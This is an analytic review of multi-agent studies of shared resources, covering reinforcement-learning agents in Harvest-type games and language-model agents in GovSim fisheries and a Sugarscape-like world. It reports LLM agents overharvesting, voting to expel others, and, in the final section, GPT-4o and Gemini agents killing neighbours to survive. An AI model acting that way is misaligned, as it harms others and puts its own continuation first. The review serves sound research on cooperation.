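The chance that a new apple grows in an empty position depends on how many apples remain within two squares of it. The chance per step is 0.1 if there are more than four, 0.05 if there are three or four, and 0.01 if there are one or two. If there are none, the chance is 0, so a bare patch stays bare until the next episode.

In an invented example of this rule, five positions form an isolated patch in the shape of a plus sign, so every position is within two squares of the others.

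| Apples left | Chance per empty position | Empty positions | Expected new apples per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 3 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 4 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

A player that always leaves three apples can pick a new one about every ten steps, or about 100 in an episode of 1,000 steps, while a player that strips the patch gets only five. At the game's default discount factor of 0.99, the future harvest is still worth about ten apples now, compared with three for taking the last three. A lone agent should therefore learn restraint, and one did when Perolat and colleagues trained it on a small map.

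Rivals make it riskier to leave apples unpicked. Suppose that in each step there is some chance that another player strips the patch. Once that chance is above roughly 1 in 45, the future harvest is worth less than the three apples, and the player does better to take them at once. It does so because the apples may not be there later, not because it has become greedier or less patient. A weapon may therefore help preserve the patch, since a player that can keep rivals away can safely leave apples on the tree.

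### Four measures of a group

When an agent learns alone, its score shows how well it is doing, but in a group every agent can become more skilled while all the scores fall. Perolat and colleagues therefore described each group by four numbers. Below, N is the number of agents, T is the number of steps in an episode, and Rᵢ is the number of apples agent i collects.

- **Efficiency** is the number of apples that the whole group collects per step, ΣRᵢ / T.
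- **Equality** is 1 − ΣᵢΣⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N ΣRᵢ), which is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. It is 1 if all agents collect the same amount. If one of twelve agents collects everything, it is 1/12.
- **Sustainability** is the average step at which the agents collect their apples. Steady picking through 1,000 steps gives about 500, while a group that strips the map by step 200 scores below 200.
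- **Peace** is the average number of agents in play, at most 12 here.

Sustainability measures when agents collect apples, not how many apples are left on the map. A group that wandered for half the episode and then collected every apple would score well, so sustainability needs to be considered together with efficiency.

### Overuse came before the fighting

Training on the open map went through three phases, which Perolat and colleagues called naïvety, tragedy and maturity.

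For about the first 900 episodes, apples stayed plentiful. The agents began by moving at random and picking the apples they walked over, slowly enough for the apples to grow back. Efficiency was already near its peak. The agents gradually learned to head for dense patches. They stopped tagging because it brought them no benefit, so the peace score rose. Part of that rise would have happened anyway, because the training schedule lowered the share of random actions, some of which are tagging shots, from 100 to 10 per cent.

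The collapse began at about episode 900. By then, the agents were picking apples so quickly that the stock had no time to recover. At the low point, they collected fewer than half as many apples per episode as they had when they moved at random. In a recorded episode from this period, no apples were left after about 500 steps and no more could grow.

From about episode 1,500, efficiency and sustainability recovered while the peace score fell. The agents first learned to tag when very few apples were left, because removing a rival let an agent get an apple the rival would have taken. With more training, they also tagged when apples were more plentiful. Efficiency and sustainability eventually rose slightly above their pre-collapse levels.

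The agents' own overuse thus caused the scarcity, and the scarcity came before the conflict. This order fits the idea that agents learn to attack when resources run short, but it is weaker evidence than the Gathering experiments, in which Leibo and colleagues set the supply of apples and compared separate training runs. In the commons game, the agents got better at moving around the map as apples became scarcer, so by episode 1,500 they may have been better able to learn to aim, whatever the supply. One could separate the two effects by continuing to train agents from the end of the first phase on a map where apples regrow however many the agents pick. If tagging still appeared at about the same time, scarcity would not be the reason.

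The spread of tagging to richer conditions is harder to explain by an immediate shortage, but the regrowth rule could explain it. In Gathering, removing a rival gains nothing when there are more apples than one player can pick. In the commons game, an apple left on the tree also helps other apples grow. In the plus-shaped patch, a rival that reduces three apples to two cuts the expected regrowth from 0.10 to 0.03 per step, which leaves less for an agent that would harvest there later. That agent may gain more by tagging the rival early, while the patch is still productive, than by waiting until one apple is left. Perolat and colleagues did not test this explanation. The spread could also have a simpler cause, such as a neural network applying what it learned in sparse patches to similar views.

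### Why more fighting left more apples

When agents tag one another often, fewer of them harvest at any moment, and the apples have time to grow back. Perolat and colleagues describe this as reducing the effective population below the number that the orchard can support. Keeping an average of four of the twelve agents out of play takes 160 tags in a 1,000-step episode, since each tag removes one agent for 25 steps.

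They also trained a group that could not tag. Its final sustainability was considerably lower, and the agents often used up the apples before the episode ended. The ability to tag therefore protected the apples, and longer training alone does not explain the recovery in the main experiment.

The comparison doesn't show how tagging had this effect. Tagging may work only by removing harvesters, but the risk of being hit might also make agents keep further apart or stay out of patches that other agents occupy. One test would be to replace the beam with random time-outs, as frequent as those in the main experiment. If the orchard did just as well, the lower number of harvesters would explain the whole effect.

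The recovery also brought agents only slightly above their starting level, which is what they collect by moving at random. The result does not show that fighting is a good way to manage a commons, because these agents had no other way to reduce the harvest. They could not agree on quotas or take turns, and an apple that one of them left might not survive.

### Territory and inequality

If tagging works by keeping others out, the only agent able to tag should be able to turn part of the commons into private property. Perolat and colleagues tested this by giving the tagging beam to only one of the twelve agents. The armed agent consistently stayed in a smaller part of the map than the others and collected more apples. It drove the others out of its area and kept a healthy stock of apples there, while the eleven unarmed agents depleted most of the rest of the map.

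Like the lone agent, the armed agent shows restraint because it can later pick whatever it leaves on the tree. Economists make this argument for private ownership of natural resources, and people have also divided shared fisheries into territories. The experiment supports only part of the argument, because the territory did not help the eleven agents outside it. Each had one fewer competitor but a smaller orchard. They also could not challenge the owner, because the researchers had given it alone the ability to use force.

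In the next experiment, all twelve agents could tag, and the researchers varied how easy it was to defend a place. Three maps had apples in the same positions. The first divided them into walled regions with one entrance each, the second added two entrances to each region, and the third had no walls. A fourth map also had one entrance per region, but the apples in one corner region were closer together and so regrew faster.

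Inequality was higher on the maps with single entrances. The agent that first learned to shut others out of a region could take most of the apples for a long time. Its lead eventually disappeared on the ordinary single-entrance map, but the other agents never caught up on the map where one region was richer than the rest. Learning early brought no lasting advantage on maps with more entrances or no walls. Three of the maps had the same number and arrangement of apples, so the differences between those three came from the walls.

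The researchers picked the agent that had done best in the first 1,000 episodes and followed it through the rest of training. An agent chosen this way has probably had some luck, so its lead would tend to shrink even if nothing about the game changed. The fading lead on the ordinary walled map is therefore weak evidence that the other agents learned to break in. On the unequal map the lead lasted, which is much stronger evidence of a real advantage, because luck would not have kept the same agent ahead for so long.

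### What each agent gains by tagging

Perolat and colleagues used a Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, because the two-by-two payoff table used for Gathering does not work for twelve players. They assumed that every player chooses between two policies, one that tags and one that does not. The diagram shows the average reward of each policy for every possible split of the players between the two.

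After 3,000 episodes of training, a player earned more with the tagging policy however many others used it, so the only stable outcome was for all twelve to tag. The group collected the most when five players tagged and seven did not. As in other social dilemmas, each player's best choice led to a worse total. Unusually, though, the group did best when some players tagged rather than when none did. This fits the run without tagging, in which the agents ruined the orchard.

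The diagram also shows how one player's choice not to tag affects the others. After 500 episodes, each additional non-tagger lowered the rewards of all the other players, both taggers and non-taggers, presumably because it added a harvester and meant fewer interruptions for everyone else. After 3,000 episodes, the effect depended on whether a player tagged. Once more than five players did not tag, each additional non-tagger raised the rewards of the remaining taggers and lowered those of the other non-taggers. One can read this as a sign of territory, because taggers then face one fewer armed rival, while non-taggers share what is left of the commons with one more harvester.

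The equilibrium holds only for a choice between these two policies. The diagram does not include, for example, a policy of tagging only agents that strip patches, so it does not rule out that such a policy would be better for everyone.

### Agents that mind being behind

All the agents so far cared only about their own apples. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave agents a dislike of unequal rewards, using a formula that economists had developed to explain how people behave in laboratory games. With N agents, the utility of agent i is

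Uᵢ = rᵢ − [α / (N − 1)] Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − [β / (N − 1)] Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

where the sums run over all other agents j. The α term is a loss for being behind others, and the β term is a loss for being ahead. Hughes and colleagues loosely call the first envy and the second guilt. Agents rarely pick apples in the same step, so in the game the formula compares running totals of recent rewards, in which older apples count for less. Every agent can see these totals for all the others, which the agents in the original commons game could not.

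One study used a version of Harvest with five agents, slower regrowth and a different beam. A hit takes 50 points from the target and one point from the shooter, and a miss has no penalty. The target now stays on the map after a hit and can keep picking apples.

Ordinary selfish agents depleted the orchard. When all five agents had guilt, they did slightly better. Envy improved both the number of apples collected and sustainability much more, even when only one of the five agents had it. According to Hughes and colleagues, the envious agent fined the agents that overharvested, and those agents learned to stop.

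The formula explains why an envious agent would give up reward to fine another agent. With five agents and α at 5, the setting that gave the strongest results, an envious agent loses 1.25 points of utility per step for each point by which another agent is ahead. If a rival's recent total is four points higher, the loss is 5 per step. A successful shot takes one point from the shooter and 50 from the rival's total, which ends that loss at once, so the shooter can benefit without gaining any apples.

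Guilt is less useful in Harvest because who is ahead changes quickly with the position of the apples, so guilt is a poor indicator of whether an agent is harvesting sustainably. A fine, by contrast, comes soon after the agent picks. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the envy signal, effective policing did not develop. This supports their view that fines teach agents by immediately imposing a loss that would otherwise come hundreds of steps later.

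Each hit takes 51 points from the group, the value of 51 apples. Hughes and colleagues found that these fines used up a large part of what the group gained from the healthier orchard. They report this loss but not the number of hits. A reader can still gauge how aggressive an envious group is from the gap between apples collected and points earned, since only fines can create it.

### Agents with a target for sharing

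McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, took a different approach. They gave each agent a target for how reward should be divided between itself and the others. The actual division is an angle,

θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

and the agent's utility is its own reward minus w times the distance between θ and its target. A target of 0° means that the agent wants reward only for itself, 45° means equal shares, and 90° means that all reward should go to others. The weight w was 0.2.

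HarvestPatch arranges apples in separate patches, and a patch is permanently lost when a player takes its last apple. The game has the same fines as the game of Hughes and colleagues. McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, five of which played at a time. In some populations all agents had the same target, while in others the targets varied around an average.

| Population | Total reward per episode | Equality |
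|---|---|---|
| All at 0° (selfish) | 588 | 0.90 |
| All at 45° (equal shares) | 666 | 0.97 |
| All at 90° (altruistic) | 1,553 | 0.29 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 |

The altruists earned more than twice as much as the selfish agents, but a few of them got most of the reward. Since every altruist wanted the others to have the reward, most held back while a small number specialised in eating. Mixed populations with a high average target earned somewhat less in total but divided it far more evenly. The difference between selfish agents and those that wanted equal shares is too small to mean much, given the variation between populations.

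McKee and colleagues studied one successful mixed population over 100 episodes to see how these preferences affected what agents did. Agents with higher targets were more likely to leave the last apple in a patch and kept further away from other agents. Spreading out protects the patches in much the same way as territories do, and here it did not depend on one agent driving the others off. The researchers do not report how often agents with different targets used the beam, so the results link concern for others to less depletion but not to less aggression.

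They report that, early in training, the selfish agents fired at one another so often that the fines made their rewards negative. The agents soon learned not to, but then depleted the patches anyway.

This is the reverse of what happened in the original commons game, where selfish agents learned to tag more and the orchard recovered. The most likely reason is that the beams have different effects. A time-out immediately frees apples for the shooter, whereas a fine takes a point from the shooter and leaves the rival in place. A selfish agent could gain from fining only if the rival learned to stay away, and that gain would be slow, uncertain and shared with everyone else. The two games also differ in other ways, including the number of players, the learning method and the speed of regrowth. A direct comparison of the beams would be easy to set up, because *Quantifying the effects of environment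 and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* uses HarvestPatch with a beam that removes players. One could train the same agents with each beam in the same orchard.

Apples ran out in both games, but selfish agents learned to attack only in the game where an attack removed a competitor. In the other game, an attack only hurt the competitor, and the agents learned not to do it. If the beam is the reason for this difference, the claim that scarcity makes selfish agents attack is too general.

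### When a shot is a punishment

Hughes et al. and McKee et al. both call their beam a punishment beam. When selfish agents use it, the name describes only the designers' intention. The envious agents come closer to punishing in the ordinary sense, because they respond to something the target has done, and the target can avoid further fines by changing its behaviour.

Yet the envy formula has no term for depletion. An envious agent has as much reason to fine a neighbour that gets ahead by harvesting a rich patch carefully as one that gets ahead by overharvesting. The fines happen to protect the orchard because overharvesting is a quick way to get ahead. Hughes and colleagues suggest two further reasons why the fines fall mainly on overharvesters: keeping away from the envious agent may itself mean harvesting less, and envious agents avoid shooting one another for fear of being shot back.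 In a game where the most careful agents were also the most productive, neither effect would stop envious agents from fining them.

### Defence and attack in Melting Pot

Harvest games later became part of Melting Pot, a collection of games that tests how agents behave with unfamiliar partners. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, found that agents trained to maximise the whole group's reward were often less robust with such partners than agents trained on their own reward. Rewarding agents for the common good may therefore work well among agents with the same training but fail when an agent trained differently joins them.

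The enlarged version in *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) contains several test situations about this problem. In one, five agents share an orchard with two visitors that strip every patch they reach but never fire, because they were penalised for firing during training. The designers' solution is for the five to harvest sparingly and hit any visitor that comes too close to a patch. This is aggression by the definition used here, even though the visitors have attacked nobody. It defends the resource and is not quite punishment, since the shot comes before the visitor has taken anything. Without speech or fences, the agents have hardly any other way to defend a patch.

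Other versions put the apples in rooms. If one agent can defend a room's entrance, as in the walled maps of Perolat and colleagues, the shared problem splits into several private ones that are much easier to learn. In a version called Partnership, a room has two entrances and needs two defenders, who must also trust each other not to deplete the apples inside. Agapiou and colleagues note that agents could in principle take turns in a room, which would be just as productive and fairer, but report that they have never seen agents learn to do this on their own.

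In another game, Territory, the resource is land. Players claim sections of wall by painting them, and each claimed section yields one point per hundred steps on average. Two hits remove a player for the rest of the episode, and its sections become free to claim. A player that holds 20 sections with 500 steps to go can expect about 100 more points from them, so its neighbours have a lot to gain by removing it, even though the resource is not running out. But two hits on a section destroy it permanently, so fighting in Territory can leave less for everyone, whereas in the commons game it gave the apples time to recover.

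The attackers that Agapiou and colleagues built for this game trained on the ordinary map with the ordinary rewards, which gave them nothing for shooting. They became aggressive because they trained among other agents that were rewarded for shooting. An agent may therefore attack because its former partners did, so a count of attacks at one level of supply will reflect that history as well as any effect of scarcity.

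## Overuse without attack: language-model agents sharing a common pool

In the commons game, learned agents first overharvested the apples and later began removing one another. In GovSim, the simulation Piatti and colleagues used for their fishery, agents can overharvest but cannot attack one another.

### The arithmetic of the lake

A run lasts up to twelve months. Each month, the five agents choose their catches privately, and the program applies them simultaneously. A moderator then announces what each agent caught, and the agents discuss it. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses permanently and the run ends.

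The remaining fish double each month, up to 100 tons, so the five agents can each take 10 tons a month indefinitely. The table shows what happens if each tries to take 11.

| Month | Fish at the start | Total catch | Fish left | After doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 55 | 45 | 90 |
| 2 | 90 | 55 | 35 | 70 |
| 3 | 70 | 55 | 15 | 30 |
| 4 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

In the fourth month, the agents try to take more than the lake holds, so the program allocates the last 30 tons at random, one ton at a time. Each agent ends up with about 39 tons, compared with the 120 tons it would get by taking 10 tons a month for a year.

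The agents could have prevented this collapse as late as month 4. In month 3, a total catch of 20 tons would have left 50 tons, enough to refill the lake. In month 4, they could still have restored it by catching nothing that month and a total of 10 tons the next.

### What the 2024 models did

Piatti and colleagues also used the same arithmetic in two other stories. In one, shepherds send flocks to a shared pasture, and each flock eats a hectare of grass. In the other, factory owners make widgets, and each pallet pollutes 1 per cent of a shared river. Five copies of one model played each of the three stories five times, which gives 15 runs per model. The paper reports fifteen models, although its detailed results list sixteen. Only five models ever kept a resource going for the full year.

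| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution | Runs that lasted 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 8 of 15 |
| Claude-3 Opus | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 7 of 15 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 6 of 15 |
| Qwen-110B | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 15 |
| GPT-4 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 15 |

GPT-4o had the highest survival rate, at 53.3 per cent. With seven of the other models, the agents used up the whole stock in the first month of every run and received 20 units each, a sixth of what they could have had.

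The results depended heavily on the story, even though the arithmetic was the same. GPT-4-turbo sustained the fishery in all five runs but lasted only two months on the pasture in all five. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier because agents have to think only about fish, whereas on the pasture they have to think about both sheep and grass. Claude-3 Opus does not fit this explanation, since it did better on the pasture than at the lake.

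A group can survive without using the resource well. In the fishery, GPT-4o's agents caught an average of 71 tons each over the year and GPT-4-turbo's caught 109, out of a possible 120. GPT-4o's agents could have caught much more without depleting the fishery.

Each run starts with a full stock, and no agent needs a minimum catch to stay in the game, so the agents that emptied the stock in the first month were not responding to a shortage. The agents also have no way to attack each other. These collapses therefore show overuse creating scarcity, but are not evidence that scarcity leads to conflict.

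### Poor foresight or plain selfishness

Piatti and colleagues think that most models failed because they could not predict how greedy actions would affect the group in the long run. Another possible explanation is that the agents understood these effects and acted selfishly anyway.

A selfish agent has a reason to overfish a little. Suppose the lake is full and the other four take 10 tons each. An agent that takes 11 gains a ton and leaves 98 tons for the next month. The group then has to take 48 tons instead of 50 to refill the lake. If all five share that loss equally, the overfisher gives up 0.4 tons and is still 0.6 tons ahead.

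An agent that empties the lake gets the remaining 60 tons once, while restraint would earn it 120 tons over the year. Because the agents' instructed goal is long-run income, a selfish agent that understood the lake and trusted the others would overfish slightly but not empty it. Such selfishness explains a slow decline better than it explains the first-month collapses that were typical of the weaker models.

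Distrust could still explain a sudden collapse. An agent that expects the others to take everything has no reason to leave any fish, a motive game theorists call fear. A run with a single agent on the lake would help separate the explanations. If the agent still emptied the lake, neither distrust nor rivalry could be the cause. Perolat and colleagues ran this kind of test with a reinforcement learner, and it learned restraint.

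Piatti and colleagues looked for the missing skill by giving each model short arithmetic problems about the three stories. Models that could work out the sustainable catch tended to survive longer, which supports their explanation. But some models could do the calculation and still exhausted the resource. Llama-3-70B found the right answer in at least 97 per cent of the problems that told it to assume equal catches, yet when asked to choose its own catch, it chose a sustainable one at most 4 per cent of the time. Claude-3 Opus answered the river problems correctly almost every time, but ruined the river in the first month of all five runs. These models either did not do the calculation when making their own choices or did not act on the result.

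An experiment with the prompt points to the first of these. Piatti and colleagues added a statement to each agent's memory that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink the next month. They call this universalization, after the moral test of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. With the statement added, groups lasted four months longer on average, and each agent collected an average of 29 more units. In the fishery, groups of Llama-3-70B agents had collapsed in the first month, but now survived all five runs. The same happened at the river, but on the pasture they still collapsed at once.

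The sentence reminds the agents of the consequences and also gives them the sustainable amount. If they had simply wanted as much as possible regardless of the consequences, the reminder should not have changed much. But an agent can follow the number without any moral reasoning, and can treat it as a limit that the others will respect too. Testing a prompt that keeps the number but drops the "if everyone" part would show how much of the improvement comes from the moral test.

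### Talk and a greedy newcomer

To test the effect of the monthly discussion, Piatti and colleagues removed it for the four best models. The share of catches above the sustainable level rose from about 24 to 45 per cent, averaged over those models and the three stories. When discussion was allowed, the agents agreed in most conversations on a limit at or below the sustainable level.

The effect of talk on survival is less clear. Groups that could not talk lasted about a month less on average, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4o's fishery survived every run with or without talk, but its river lasted 9.2 months with talk and 2.4 without. Qwen-110B's fishery lasted longer without talk. Talk clearly reduced overuse, but these runs do not support the claim that cooperation depends on it.

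The agents rarely quarrelled. Excuses and attempts to punish someone together made up about 1 per cent of what they said. That figure is rough, because a language model did the classification and a human checker agreed with it 72 per cent of the time. When one agent took far too much, the others expressed concern and proposed limits.

In another test, four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into a routine before a fifth joined. The newcomer's prompt described it as interested only in making money, indifferent to whether any fish remained, and willing to break rules. The survival rate fell from 53.3 to 33.3 per cent, and catches became much less equal. In one fishery run, the newcomer took a large catch at first and then cut back after the others talked to it.

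That drop, from 8 of 15 runs surviving to 5, is a difference of three runs. With the newcomer, all five fishery runs survived and all ten runs in the other two stories failed, but GPT-4o had often failed in those two stories without a newcomer. The experiment also changed the prompts of the original four agents to say that they cared about their village. It shows that talk can sometimes restrain a greedy agent, but it gives only a rough idea of how much damage such an agent does.

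### Repeating the fishery with other groups

In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishery scenario with eight of the original models and confirmed the main pattern. Large models kept the fish stock from collapsing with or without the universalization sentence, while smaller ones failed without it. The study ran each set-up only three times. It also left out the pasture and river scenarios, so it did not test whether the large models' failures there would recur.

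Curvo and colleagues also mixed two newer models in one group, DeepSeek-V3, which was among the best at the fishery, and GPT-4o-mini, which did poorly. They found that strong models can lead weaker ones to behave more like them. Survival alone would not have shown this, so they also examined what individual agents did. A group can also survive because restrained agents compensate for a greedy one. If four agents take 5 tons each, the fifth can take 30 and the lake still refills.

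Hundreds of agents may be unable to agree on a number, though five can do so easily. In simulations by Willis and colleagues, selfish strategies came to dominate as groups grew larger. Those agents used fixed programs and could not negotiate, so the result may reflect that as well as group size.

### A lake too small for five

In all these versions of GovSim, the lake can provide for everybody. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) introduces a version called GovSim-SelfGovern, in which the lake sometimes cannot. Each agent needs 7 units of fish per round, from its catch or its savings, and starves if it falls short, so five agents need 35 units. Rehm compared a lake that always yields 50 units with two that shrink over the first few rounds, one to a yield of 32.5 and the other to 28.

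The smallest lake can feed four agents indefinitely, but with five it collapses even if each takes only the 7 units it needs per round. The lake holds 56 units when full, and whatever remains after a round doubles, up to that limit. Four agents take 28 units, and the remaining 28 grow back to 56 every time. Five agents take 35, leaving 21, which grow to 42. After the second round, 7 remain and grow to 14, which is not enough for a third.

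The agents can also make laws. After fishing and talking, an agent may write a law as a short program, which the simulator tests on a copy of the game. The others see a one-sentence summary and a list of the immediate effects, then vote. A law can limit catches, move savings between agents, or expel an agent permanently. Expulsion removes another agent and so counts as aggression in the broad sense used here, although a majority has to approve it and may expel some of its own members. Rehm compared these groups with others that could talk but not make laws, using eight models and 40 runs per condition.

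| | Yield 50 | Yield 32.5 | Yield 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that lasted 12 rounds with nobody starving, without laws | 52.5% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| The same, with laws | 75.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| Rounds in which the group took more than the yield, without laws | 20.8% | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| The same, with laws | 19.8% | 53.1% | 57.7% |
| Proposed laws that could expel someone | 117 of 852 | 200 of 688 | 147 of 631 |
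| Expulsion laws that passed | 3 | 5 | 5 |

Groups took more than the yield much more often in the two smaller lakes. Five agents that each take the necessary 7 units already exceed both of those yields, so this is not a sign that scarcity made them greedier. In the largest lake, for example, GPT-5.4 Mini's groups took 35 units per round, divided equally, and survived every run. In the smallest, every run ended after seven rounds. Across the experiments, a single agent almost never took more than the whole group's sustainable catch.

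Newer models did not reliably succeed even in the largest lake. Without laws, Claude Haiku 4.5's groups ruined the lake in all five runs, after fewer than three rounds on average. Mistral Large 3's groups never took more than the yield, but on average only 1.6 of their five agents were alive at the end. The others starved because they caught too little, even though the lake was healthy, so the number of deaths is a poor measure of scarcity.

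Laws seemed to help when resources were plentiful, raising the number of successful runs from 21 to 30 out of 40. The improvement was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for the six comparisons. Laws made almost no difference in the smaller lakes.

### How the agents shared out the shortage

About 14 per cent of the laws that agents proposed in the largest lake could expel someone, compared with 29 per cent in the middle lake and 23 per cent in the smallest. Scarcity went with a larger share of such proposals, but the share did not rise steadily as the lake shrank, and hardly any of the proposals succeeded. Agents much preferred laws that limited catches or gave payments to the poor.

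In the smallest lake, agents voted on 118 expulsion laws that named who would be expelled. Expelling one agent would have been enough, but 91 of these laws named at least two. The agents named in a law almost never voted for it, and those who would have stayed seldom did.

One of the 91 passed, by three votes to two. It expelled four of the five agents, including its author, and three of the four voted for it. The author had described the selection as a fair lottery, but the program ranked agents by how long they had been in the game. The group was the only one with ordinary lawmaking to get through the smallest lake without starvation. Rehm's measure counts it as an intact community because expelled agents do not count as starved, even though the law left only one agent fishing.

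Giving a group a common treasury of 100 units worked better. If the agents passed a law to distribute it, the treasury could cover the smallest lake's shortfall of 7 units per round for 14 rounds, which is longer than the game lasts. Eleven of 40 groups finished the game without starvation, ten of them with all five agents still present. Proposals to expel someone fell from 147 to 49. Most groups still failed, so having enough to share did not ensure that the agents shared it in time.

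When Rehm switched on extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before it answers, another eleven groups succeeded, all by expelling members. Across the 15 reasoning groups that reached the last round, with or without starvation, an average of about two agents remained in a lake that could feed four. Extended reasoning thus had the same success rate as the treasury but quite different results for the agents.

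Rehm also tested unequal power by letting one agent pass laws without a vote. Every expulsion law then took effect, but only six of 40 groups avoided starvation, an improvement that could be due to chance. Removing the vote was not enough to solve the problem, although these groups also passed fewer laws than the voting groups did.

Timing may be part of the reason. All seven groups that expelled someone within the first three rounds avoided starvation, compared with one of the six that waited until the seventh round or later. The early groups may have been better off to begin with. Rehm relates the pattern to *Draining the energy commons* (Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026), which found that agents drew down a shared energy reserve impatiently instead of planning ahead.

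### What scarcity did to the vote

In a full game, a shortage changes many things, including how long the group lasts and which laws its members write. Rehm therefore asked models to vote on a single law expelling one named agent. The prompts differed only in the description of the lake, whether the law expelled the voter or another agent, and any added notes. Across all versions, when models voted without extended reasoning, approval was about 18 percentage points higher for the middle lake than for the largest, and 50 points higher for the smallest than for the largest.

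This is direct evidence that describing a shortage makes these models more willing to remove an agent, but the descriptions also included whether all the agents could survive. Voters read that all five could survive on the largest lake without removing anyone, but that only four could survive on the smallest. The models may therefore have voted to expel an agent because doing so would save the others. Describing an equally severe shortage in which expelling someone saves nobody would show whether scarcity has an effect of its own.

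The way a law presents an expulsion can affect approval more than the shortage does. In another experiment, Rehm took a law from one of the games and varied when it would expel someone. When the expulsion was immediate and voters saw the name, approval was 2.6 per cent for the largest lake and 18.4 per cent for the smallest. When the law would expel someone only after the stock fell further, so that no name appeared in the list of effects, approval was 49.1 and 54.7 per cent. At least two thirds of the voters mentioned the expulsion when they explained their vote, so they had not overlooked it.

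A follow-up tested the effects of naming and delay separately. When expulsion was immediate, hiding the name of the agent to be expelled raised approval only from 9 to 15 per cent. Delaying the expulsion as well raised it to 55 per cent. Naming the agent in a delayed expulsion lowered approval to 33 per cent, mostly because voters turned against the law when it named them.

Voters were also much less willing to expel themselves than others, but a short note in the prompt could reverse this. Without a note, 34 per cent of voters in the smallest lake approved their own expulsion. A note about duty to the community raised this to 91 per cent, and one about self-interest lowered it to 2.5 per cent. The duty note also praised such laws and promised that sacrifice would be rewarded, so its effect is probably larger than that of a cooperative attitude alone.

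## Language-model agents that can kill for energy

In Rehm's fishery, agents could remove another agent only by passing a law, and most of the proposals failed. Masumori and Ikegami let each agent, acting alone, kill another and keep its energy. In their most striking result, agents run by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials when there was no food. That figure comes from a very small test and depends more on one sentence in the prompt than on how the researchers changed the food supply.

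### A world with energy but no stated goal

The simulation follows Sugarscape, a model from 1996 in which simple programs roam a grid and gather sugar to stay alive. In this version, a language model chooses each agent's actions. The grid is 30 by 30 cells, and an agent sees only the five-by-five square around it. A step uses 2 units of energy, standing still or sending a message uses 1, and producing offspring uses 150. A food source gives 50 units.

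The prompt gives the agents no goal, but it presents killing more favorably than sharing. It mentions what an agent gains by killing but no benefit from sharing. It also mentions no penalty for attacking and no chance that an attack might fail. The reply form has separate lines for the move and the attack, so an agent, unlike a player in Gathering, can attack without giving up a step.

Before it acts, each agent must also describe its "thoughts and feelings". Its status report lists its parent, its descendants, how many steps it has survived and any agents that have attacked it. Both encourage the model to write as a character whose life is at stake.

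### Attacks where food kept growing back

Masumori and Ikegami first let agents run by GPT-4o-mini reproduce in a resource-rich world, without attacks or sharing. The population grew so fast that running the model became too expensive. For the next runs, they capped the population at 60, allowed attacks and sharing, and ran the simulation for 1,000 steps.

Only agents run by GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked in these crowded runs. GPT-4o's agents shared a lot and attacked occasionally. Gemini 2.5 Flash's agents tended to attack less often when sharing was more common. GPT-4.1-mini's agents tried to reproduce often and shared very little.

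Food grew back throughout, so starvation is not necessary for these models to attack. Killing an agent in a rich world yields more energy than killing a starving one. One agent whose prompt the paper reproduces held 343 units, as much as it would get from nearly seven food sources. The population cap may have added another motive, because the prompt allows an agent to reproduce only while there are fewer than 60 agents. In a full world, killing a neighbour makes room for a child. Masumori and Ikegami did not vary the cap, so it is unknown how many of the attacks it caused.

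### Two agents and no food

The figure of 83.3 per cent comes from a separate starvation test, in which two neighbouring agents have 20 units of energy each and no food. An agent that stands still can last about 20 steps, while one that walks in search of food lasts about ten. Killing the neighbour at once brings up to 20 more units, enough to stand still for another 20 steps. If both agents stand still for ten steps first, only 10 units are left to take. Each agent also has a reason to strike first, since the other may be about to attack.

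The two agents have enough energy for at most 40 steps between them, and killing or sharing only moves some of it from one to the other. No food ever arrives, so an attacker only delays its own death. The agents see only a few cells, so they cannot know that no food is coming, and holding out a little longer might look worthwhile to them.

Masumori and Ikegami ran the test with eight models and two prompts. The "game" prompt adds the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" and leaves the rules unchanged. The table gives the percentage of trials with at least one attack or gift.

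| Model | Attack, standard prompt | Gift, standard prompt | Attack, "game" prompt | Gift, "game" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 0 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 16.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 83.3 | 0 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0 | 0 | 50.0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

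One sentence in the paper describes Gemini 2.5 Flash as peaceful only under the standard prompt, which is the reverse of the result in the table. The table is more likely to be right, because the paper reports elsewhere that both Gemini models attacked in half of the standard trials.

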